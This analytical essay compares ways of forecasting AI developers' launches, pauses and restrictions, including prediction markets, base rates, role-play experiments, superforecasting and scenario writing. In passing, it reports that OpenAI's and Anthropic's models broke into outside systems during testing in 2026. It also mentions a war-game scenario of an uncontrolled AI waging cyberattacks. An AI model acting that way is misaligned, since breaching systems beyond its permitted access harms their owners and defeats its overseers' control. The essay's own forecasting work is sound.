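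When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its rivals moved ahead. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each overtook the old Astra on some measures before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, 60 for Carbon and about 57 for the old Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra had scored between the old Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, releasing it in October would have kept OpenAI closer to its rivals for a few weeks, but still behind Fable 5.2.

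This looks like replacement, since rivals filled the space OpenAI left. Fable 5.2 arrived 15 days earlier than its release rhythm implied, but forecasts based on rhythm miss by that much on average, so this is no evidence that Anthropic hurried. Only the launch date Anthropic had in mind before 28 September would show whether it did.

OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own reason to pause in August, since each had found that its models had broken into outside systems during testing. This explains the pauses more simply than imitation does. Anthropic's November delay is a better test of imitation because no shared incident caused it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by echoing the call for guardrails. That is much easier than postponing a training run, which OpenAI still has several weeks to do.

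Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) suggests why a matching delay is unlikely. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI may have chosen that timing deliberately, although a launch 75 days after its last flagship would be unsurprising anyway.

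### Forecasts on record

Forecasts published before an event are better evidence than explanations written afterwards, which are subject to hindsight bias. Several platforms had questions about pauses. Metaculus, where forecasters estimate probabilities for public questions, asked in *labs pausing large training runs* (2024) whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons.

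In February 2025 traders on Manifold, a market that uses play money, gave a 4 per cent chance that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause on large training runs (Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*). The Metaculus estimate was 2.5 per cent by June and had fallen to 0.1 per cent by October.

Part of that fall came from the deadline getting closer. If the monthly chance had stayed the same, the forecast would have fallen from 2.5 per cent in June to about 1 per cent in October. Forecasters had therefore cut their estimate of the monthly risk about tenfold. Their growing confidence rested on a short record with no pauses. They were right about 2025, but OpenAI's August pause came only ten months after the October forecast.

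Twenty-eight forecasters on Metaculus estimated the chance that a developer would pause training because of a dangerous capability. They put it at 3 per cent if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication before 2025 and 1 per cent if none did. They evidently thought that even an alarming result would rarely lead to a pause. No model passed, so Metaculus annulled the first question and resolved the second as No. A related Metaculus question, on whether three AI companies would jointly commit to constraining their models' capabilities before 2026, stood at 10 per cent in mid-2025 and also resolved as No.

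Kalshi offered a real-money contract for 2026 on whether xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI training or development for safety reasons before 2027. On 8 June traders priced a pause at 13 per cent, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*.

That price is close to what the simplest base rate would have given. Four companies over the remaining 29 weeks make about 2.3 developer-years. If each has a yearly chance p of pausing, and their choices are independent, a 13 per cent chance of at least one pause means:

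1 − (1 − p)^2.3 = 0.13, so p ≈ 6 per cent

The rule of succession gives the same figure after 15 developer-years without a pause. Traders may have reached it in some other way, but nothing in the price suggests they had information beyond a simple count. The price was still a better forecast than a flat line at zero, which would have ruled out what happened ten weeks later.

Whether that event counted depends on the wording. The Kalshi contract covers a pause on "any model" or on any other AI research, while the Metaculus question was about a pause on all runs above some size. The table applies both definitions to the pauses of 2026, ignoring the deadlines.

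| Pause | All training runs above a certain size | Any training or research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Probably not, since it covered particular kinds of training | Yes |
| Anthropic, August | No, since it covered only riskier training | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Arguably, since it covered the most capable models | Yes |
| Anthropic, November to January | No, since it postponed one model's pretraining | Probably, if a postponed start counts as a pause |

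There was perhaps one pause in 2026 by the narrow definition, and there were three or four by the broad one. Part of the difference between 0.1 per cent and 13 per cent may therefore come from how the questions were framed rather than from a change of mind. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, an even broader question, stood at 25 per cent in May 2026. A delayed product counts if the company names safety as the main reason, so Meta's delay might qualify. Very few people had traded on the question, so its price deserves little weight.

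Prices changed quickly once pauses had happened. On 10 October traders on Polymarket gave a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). That was three times the June price for a pause by any of four companies, even though it covered only three weeks. Traders didn't yet know that OpenAI had resumed training. Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, a month after the contract's deadline, so traders may have overreacted, or they may have judged the company correctly but got the date wrong, and a single price isn't enough to tell which.

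Release dates allow one direct comparison between a market and a trend. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release* (Miller, 2026) reports that a week before the launch, Polymarket traders gave only a 38 per cent chance that the model would be available by 31 May. If the gap between the two previous Opus releases had repeated, the model would have launched on 19 April, six weeks before that deadline. The model did launch before the deadline, so a bet based on the trend would have won. Miller is the only source for the price, and one gap is weak evidence for a forecast, but in this case traders seem to have given too little weight to a simple pattern.

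### A record that would settle it

Supporters of trend extrapolation can point to several flagship models that were released near the expected date, and critics can point to the pauses. Both groups choose their examples after the fact. They could settle more of the dispute by registering forecasts before developers make their next decisions.

Each quarter, the people running the register would ask whether each frontier developer will release a flagship model, restrict one, pause some training, or weaken a published safety rule. They would define these events in advance and record a probability from each method. A trend forecaster would have to specify which releases belong in the series and how to convert a capability curve into a probability. The simplest method for comparison would be a base rate from earlier quarters. The scoring would give quarters in which nothing happened the same weight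 as quarters with surprises.

Suppose that a restriction or pause happens in 10 per cent of cases. One forecaster always says 10 per cent. A better one correctly gives 30 per cent to the riskiest fifth of cases and 5 per cent to the rest. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), and lower is better. The first forecaster's expected score is 0.090 and the second's is 0.080. Single results are so noisy that it would take roughly 300 resolved questions to distinguish that gap reliably from luck.

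Asking four questions about each of four developers every quarter would give 64 questions a year, so the comparison would take nearly five years. It would take longer if the developers' choices are related, as they were in August. Forecasting release dates would give an answer sooner, because an error in days contains more information than a yes-or-no result.

The register would still miss cancelled launches and unannounced pauses. To help fill this gap, Anthropic and OpenAI could each give the independent evaluators they have promised to admit a sealed record of planned launch dates and training schedules at the start of a quarter, which the evaluators could publish a year later. Researchers could then see how often a company changed its plans, and whether it did so before or after a rival's announcement. If plans rarely change and the changes follow no pattern, extending the trend is about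 the best an outsider can do. If changes usually follow a failed safety test or a rival's launch, a forecaster who tracks those events should do better than one who only extends the trend.

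## Whether methods that model the developers forecast better

The main alternatives to trend extrapolation for forecasting developers' decisions are methods that model the decision-makers. Experts reason about what those people will do, volunteers role-play them, or a scenario writer scripts their choices. Researchers have tested several of these methods on governments, unions and ordinary companies, but hardly at all on AI developers.

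### Acting out a conflict

In 1999 the New Zealand government split its state-owned electricity generator into three competing companies. Contact Energy, a private rival, wanted to know how they would behave, so its executives played the generating companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the result because the players behaved so differently from how they expected real managers to behave. One of Contact's managers later said the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

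Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), which reports his first proper test of the method. He took six real disputes, wrote or borrowed a short description of each, and usually changed the names. Participants chose what happened from a list of possible decisions. Some students only read the description before choosing. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 of them sent forecasts.

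Other students acted out the dispute. Each took on one assigned role, such as a union negotiator or a finance director, before reading about the conflict. They then met in groups and argued, typically for up to an hour, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The group's decision was its forecast. Picking at random from the lists would have been right 27 per cent of the time. The students who only read the descriptions were right in 28 per cent of their forecasts, the game theorists in 37 per cent and the role-playing groups in 64 per cent.

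The game theorists' lead over the students came largely from one case, in which a drug company's board was deciding about its own product and the consumers were absent. J. Scott Armstrong, Green's frequent co-author, argued that a case without an opposing party didn't belong in a test of interaction. In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) excluded that case and put the game theorists' accuracy at 28 per cent, no better than chance, and the role-players' at 61 per cent.

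Other commentators suggested that Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. Green therefore added three more in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), after checking what kinds of conflict game theorists had tried to predict. One was a takeover battle between two American telephone companies. Another was the 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, with Syria renamed Midistan. Green dropped the answers of anyone who correctly identified a case. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

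| Conflict | Random choice | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steelmaker's new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
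| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players forecast more accurately than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If each method had an even chance of winning any one case, the role-players would have had a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. Experience didn't help the game theorists. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38 per cent of the time, and the rest were right 29 per cent of the time.

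Role-playing was more accurate still when the same role-play was run several times and the groups' most common decision was used as the forecast. That forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three of eight for the game theorists. The most common decision can be right even when most groups are wrong, as happened with the telephone takeover, where the wrong answers were spread over several options. Green estimated that ten role-plays take about 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description, which any AI policy institute could spare.

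### Doubts about the role-play results

Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, and it was not random. Researchers chose disputes that were already documented, which may be the ones with surprising endings. For six of the eight, Green or Armstrong also listed the possible decisions after the dispute was over, and someone who knows the outcome can easily leave out a tempting wrong option without meaning to.

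The scores also depend on how finely the list divides the outcomes. In the football case, 88 per cent of the game theorists in the first study correctly expected a strike, but they split over whether it would be short, medium or long, so only 29 per cent got full marks. Green tried to correct for this by asking five people to rate how useful each answer would have been, from 0 to 10. The ranking stayed the same, with role-players averaging 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and a random choice 4.1.

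Green tested game theorists and not formal models, so the results don't rule out that game theory can predict decisions. The game theorists spent less than 40 minutes on a case on average, and there is no sign that they built models. Five economics students rated their explanations for evidence of game-theory knowledge. The 33 forecasts with the highest ratings were right 48 per cent of the time and the others 33 per cent. That gap could easily be luck, but it leaves open the possibility that a worked-out model would have done better.

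Nearly all the evidence comes from the same two researchers. A review chapter, *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020), reports that role-playing was right in 56 per cent of 143 predictions and unaided experts in 16 per cent of 172, but Green reused much of this data, so the chapter can't count as a second confirmation. In 2005 Green could find no comparable studies by anyone else.

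For AI forecasting, the biggest gap is that none of these experiments included a forecaster who used a base rate. Random choice among three or four options is easy to beat. Someone who always predicted that a planned AI model would ship on time might have been right up to 94 per cent of the time in 2026, so a role-play that was right 62 per cent of the time would be useless for that question. According to the review chapter, the method also works best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. A dispute between a developer and a government over a dangerous model fits that description much better than a routine launch.

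### Imagining the other side

Most people who model a developer ask what they would do in the chief executive's place. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested this approach on nine conflicts. The 103 students were right 33 per cent of the time, and the 27 naval postgraduates, whom the researchers treated as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time. Guessing at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time. When groups acted out the roles instead, 60 per cent of the forecasts were right.

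Sherman Kent called seeing the world through a rival's eyes the first rule of intelligence work, but Green and Armstrong's result suggests the rule is of little use to someone thinking alone. Their experiment doesn't show why, though a plausible explanation is that one person can imagine what each side wants but not the sequence of offers, refusals and misunderstandings that follows when both sides pursue it.

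An expert's confidence is not much of a guide to accuracy either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts of decisions in conflicts were right 28 per cent of the time, while 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41 per cent of the time. With so few forecasts, the order might reverse in another sample, but these results give no reason to trust confident experts more.

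Experts forecast more accurately when they had to compare the case with earlier ones. In structured analogies, each expert lists similar past situations, rates how similar they are and notes how each one ended. An administrator then works out the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't override the comparison. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, found that forecasts made this way were right 46 per cent of the time on eight conflicts, against 32 per cent for experts judging unaided. Experts who thought of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, reached 60 per cent. These experts may have been better forecasters to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the method.

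Other researchers have had more modest results with structured analogies. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts about two government schemes in a European Union country, one to subsidise students' laptops and one to train parents in internet safety. A simplified version of structured analogies, in which the experts made the final forecast, was only 8.4 per cent more accurate than unaided judgement. A Delphi panel, whose members revise their forecasts anonymously after seeing the group's average and extremes, improved accuracy by 27 per cent. Five experts who met and talked until they agreed improved it by 54.4 per cent.

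The restaurant result comes from a single group, and Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help experts who used analogies. The schemes are also a poor match for a developer's choice, because the experts were predicting how many people would take up an offer. Still, the weak result for analogies is a reason to be cautious about using them in AI forecasting, where there are even fewer past cases to draw on.

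### What the intelligence agencies' tournament showed

A much larger test ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence, paid several university-led teams to forecast world events, such as whether a government would fall or a country would test a missile by a given date. The teams gave daily probabilities for about 500 questions, most of which resolved within a year. IARPA compared their forecasts with the average forecast of a control group.

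The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that it beat the control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. An hour of training in probability made volunteers about 10 per cent more accurate, and those in teams were about 23 per cent more accurate than those who worked alone. The project also grouped its best forecasters together each year. About 70 per cent of these "superforecasters" kept their rank from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely by luck alone.

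Part of the gain came from arithmetic. The project gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average away from 50 per cent. A common formula for this is:

adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average forecast and a sets the strength of the adjustment. With a = 2, an average of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent. The adjustment makes sense because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, so the average is more cautious than their combined evidence justifies.

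Accuracy fell as the questions looked further ahead, but it fell more slowly for the best forecasters. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did better than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which ran for about twenty years, accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts around five years ahead. The tournament is therefore good evidence about how well people can forecast a developer's decisions over the next few quarters, but it provides no evidence about how well they can forecast its decisions in 2031.

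The tournament results don't show whether modelling the actors beats extrapolation, because good forecasters did both. Tetlock advises starting with how often similar events happen and then adjusting for the details of the case. Many of the questions were about governments' strategic choices, but the headline gains are averaged over all the questions, including those where a base rate was enough.

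Intelligence agencies had long relied on other methods, called structured analytic techniques. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each item of evidence against each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published a test of this technique on about 50 intelligence analysts. Those who had just learned it were slightly less accurate than colleagues without training in it.

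The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and averaged them across analysts. This cut the error by 61 per cent. The task was artificial and had a calculable answer, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real events, but the correction is easy to copy. For example, a forecaster might give a model a 50 per cent chance of general release, 40 per cent of restricted release and 30 per cent of a delay. These add up to 120 per cent, so the simplest version of the correction divides each by 1.2, giving about 42, 33 and 25 per cent.

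### War games and AI 2027

Role-play is already common in AI policy, but organisers rarely use it to forecast. RAND developed its Day After exercises for nuclear crises in the 1990s and has since adapted them to AI. Participants play senior American officials in a crisis that has already started, such as a wave of cyberattacks by an AI system that nobody controls. In the original format, they then return to the present and discuss what the government should have done beforehand.

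In Intelligence Rising, a game whose designers include the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin, players run governments and AI companies over several simulated years. In 2024, the organisers described what they had learned from 43 games. They had often seen races between players become unstable, and they considered cooperation between states crucial to avoiding a catastrophe. But they were reporting facilitators' impressions. The designers had also decided in advance which technologies players could develop and what each would do, so the game's patterns may reflect those rules as much as the behaviour of real companies.

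Neither exercise has a record like Green's, because nobody compared the players' choices with a real decision. The organisers could easily fix this. If ten groups played the same developer facing the same test result, and seven restricted the model, researchers could treat that as a forecast and score it once the real company had chosen.

The AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. Its writers set the pace of events by extending trends in compute and capability, but they scripted the decisions of an invented company called OpenBrain, its Chinese rival and the US government. The story splits when a small committee has to decide whether to slow down, and the writers supplied an ending for each answer because they could not have predicted the committee's choice from trends alone.

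In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, something the scenario expects after 12 months takes about 18. Publishing the grade was unusual and commendable, although the group was assessing its own work. Because the big corporate and political decisions come later in the scenario, the grade mostly concerns the trend half of the method, which titotal had criticised on other grounds.

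One of those scripted decisions resembles something that happened. In early 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain declines to release a powerful model to the public, citing its dangers, though it mainly wants the model for its own research. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview about a year earlier than that, and there is no reason to assume it shared OpenBrain's private motive. Readers of AI 2027 would at least have had the possibility in mind, which a capability curve could not have suggested.

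A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong as a whole. If a story contains ten decisions, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going as written if the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Adding a vivid detail lowers that chance further, even though it makes the story more persuasive. Several of the scenario's writers expected its main events to come later than 2027.

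A scenario can still be worth preparing for when its exact probability is unknown. Suppose preparing for a crisis costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million. Preparation is worthwhile if the crisis has more than a 2 per cent chance of happening, so a planner only needs to know whether the probability is above that figure. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts this way and compare this to planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence officials do without first agreeing on how likely it is. They would choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for. Such a scenario wouldn't be enough for an investor deciding whether a particular model will be on sale in March, who needs the probability itself.

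### AI systems as forecasters

If AI systems forecast well, they could make many of these methods cheaper. A fair test has to use events that happened after the developers trained the models, because otherwise a model may repeat an answer from its training data. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) went further in their working paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, by collecting the forecasts before anyone knew the outcome.

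The researchers took 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. Each forecaster saw anonymous 500-word summaries of two projects at a time and chose the one that would raise more. The AI models judged every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons each, and the researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking. They did the same with the pooled choices of 346 managers, who made three comparisons each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without any technology.

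Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a correlation of 0.74 between its ranking and the real one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It put about 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order. The best investor had a correlation of 0.45 and ordered 67 per cent of the pairs correctly, while the managers had a correlation of 0.19 and ordered 56 per cent correctly. Averaging the forecasts of several models, or of models and people, didn't improve on Gemini alone.

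The lead over the managers is convincing, but the one over the best investor is not quite convincing. With only 30 projects, a gap as large as the one over the investor would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested 19 models and learned which was best only afterwards. A user would have had trouble picking the best model by general ability, because the Claude models came near the bottom and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a much larger one.

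The paper calls this strategic foresight, but it doesn't test whether AI systems can predict a strategic actor's choice. Thousands of backers decided how much each project raised, and few of them were probably trying to outguess anyone. Predicting those totals is closer to predicting next year's chip sales than to predicting whether Google will hold back a model because OpenAI just released one. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models beat people at strategic decisions in a business simulation, but the simulation's payoffs were fixed and known, unlike those real AI developers face.

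The models in the tournament are also about a year old, and newer ones may well do better. A practical next step would be to have AI systems play the roles in Green's method, since a thousand AI negotiations could cost less than ten student groups. It is unknown whether the systems would reproduce what people do under pressure or only what people write about it. A thousand runs of one model could also share the same mistake, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the forecast was right.

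### Combining a trend with a decision

Because trends work for capabilities and fail for many choices, the obvious compromise is to use each where it works. Suppose a capability curve gives a 90 per cent chance that a developer's best model will reach some level by the end of June. Suppose also that there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer will put it on general sale within three months if it does. The chance of both is:

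0.90 · 0.60 = 0.54

A forecaster who looked only at the trend and assumed that a finished model goes on sale would have said 90 per cent.

The second number, which estimates the developer's likely behaviour, adds more uncertainty to the forecast than the first, which comes from the curve. If the second could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, the combined forecast could be anywhere from 36 to 72 per cent. Raising the first from 85 to 95 per cent moves the combined forecast only from 51 to 57 per cent. An extra day of work is therefore better spent on the developer's likely behaviour than on the curve.

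As news arrives, the forecaster can update the second number with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds · (chance of the news if a release follows / chance of the news if it doesn't)

A 60 per cent chance is odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Suppose outside companies start testing the model, which happens before 60 per cent of releases but in only 20 per cent of cases where no release follows. The odds triple to 4.5, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82 per cent. The table applies the same rule to other signs, each taken separately. All the figures are invented.

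| News | Chance if a release follows | Chance if not | Updated chance of release | Combined with the 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 60% | 54% |
| Outside companies test the model | 60% | 20% | 82% | 74% |
| The developer warns of a higher risk level | 20% | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| A security incident halts some training | 10% | 40% | 27% | 25% |

Two signs with the same cause shouldn't both count in full. If a security incident leads the developer to halt training and to issue a risk warning, multiplying both ratios counts the incident twice. A delay in training may make the model less likely to reach the capability by June, so the forecaster might also have to lower the 90 per cent.

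A combined forecast can be worse than the trend alone. On average, the forecast closer to the true probability gets the better Brier score. The midpoint between the combined forecast of 54 per cent and the trend forecast of 90 per cent is 72 per cent, which corresponds to an 80 per cent chance that the developer releases the model. If the real chance of release is higher than that, the trend forecast does better. That is probably the case for an ordinary flagship in 2026. The combined forecast should do better for a model with strong cyberattack skills, because developers were by then giving such models to vetted customers first.

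Sarma and colleagues would trigger a reassessment based on signs of AI capability, including systems that complete several-week software projects on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research. A forecaster of releases would also need signs about the company, such as a new test result, a change in its published rules or a rival's launch date, and a record of how often each one came before a release. Nobody has published such a record for AI developers, so the chances in the table's second and third columns can only be guesses for now.

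### A head-to-head test

Researchers could begin with past decisions, drawing perhaps 20 at random from a full list of developers' launches, delays and restrictions in 2026. Random selection would avoid Green's problem of choosing memorable cases. People who don't follow AI would list the options for each decision, using descriptions that stop the day before it was made. Students would then act out the disguised cases, while other forecasters used base rates, structured analogies or their own judgement. The experiment could be finished in a few months, but some participants would recognise the companies despite the disguise.

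Adding role-play to a quarterly register of forecasts would be a stronger test and would need no disguises. Asking every question at several points before the expected decision, such as six months, a month and a week, would also help. If modelling the developers helps only in the last week, when leaks and test results are already appearing, its advantage comes more from news than from understanding how the companies think.

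Suppose only role-play is right on 25 per cent of decisions, only the base rate is right on 10 per cent, and the two methods are both right or both wrong on the rest. The test would then need about 120 decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The four companies that Amar Ujala counted made 44 major launches in less than eleven months. At that rate, reaching 120 decisions by forecasting the terms of every launch would take nearly two and a half years, or longer if the companies copy one another.

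The researchers should report results separately for the decisions on which the methods disagree, because only those can show which method forecasts better. If role-play or the combined forecast is more accurate on most of them, the critics of extrapolation will have shown that modelling the developers is worth the effort. If the base rate is just as accurate, forecasters can count past cases instead.
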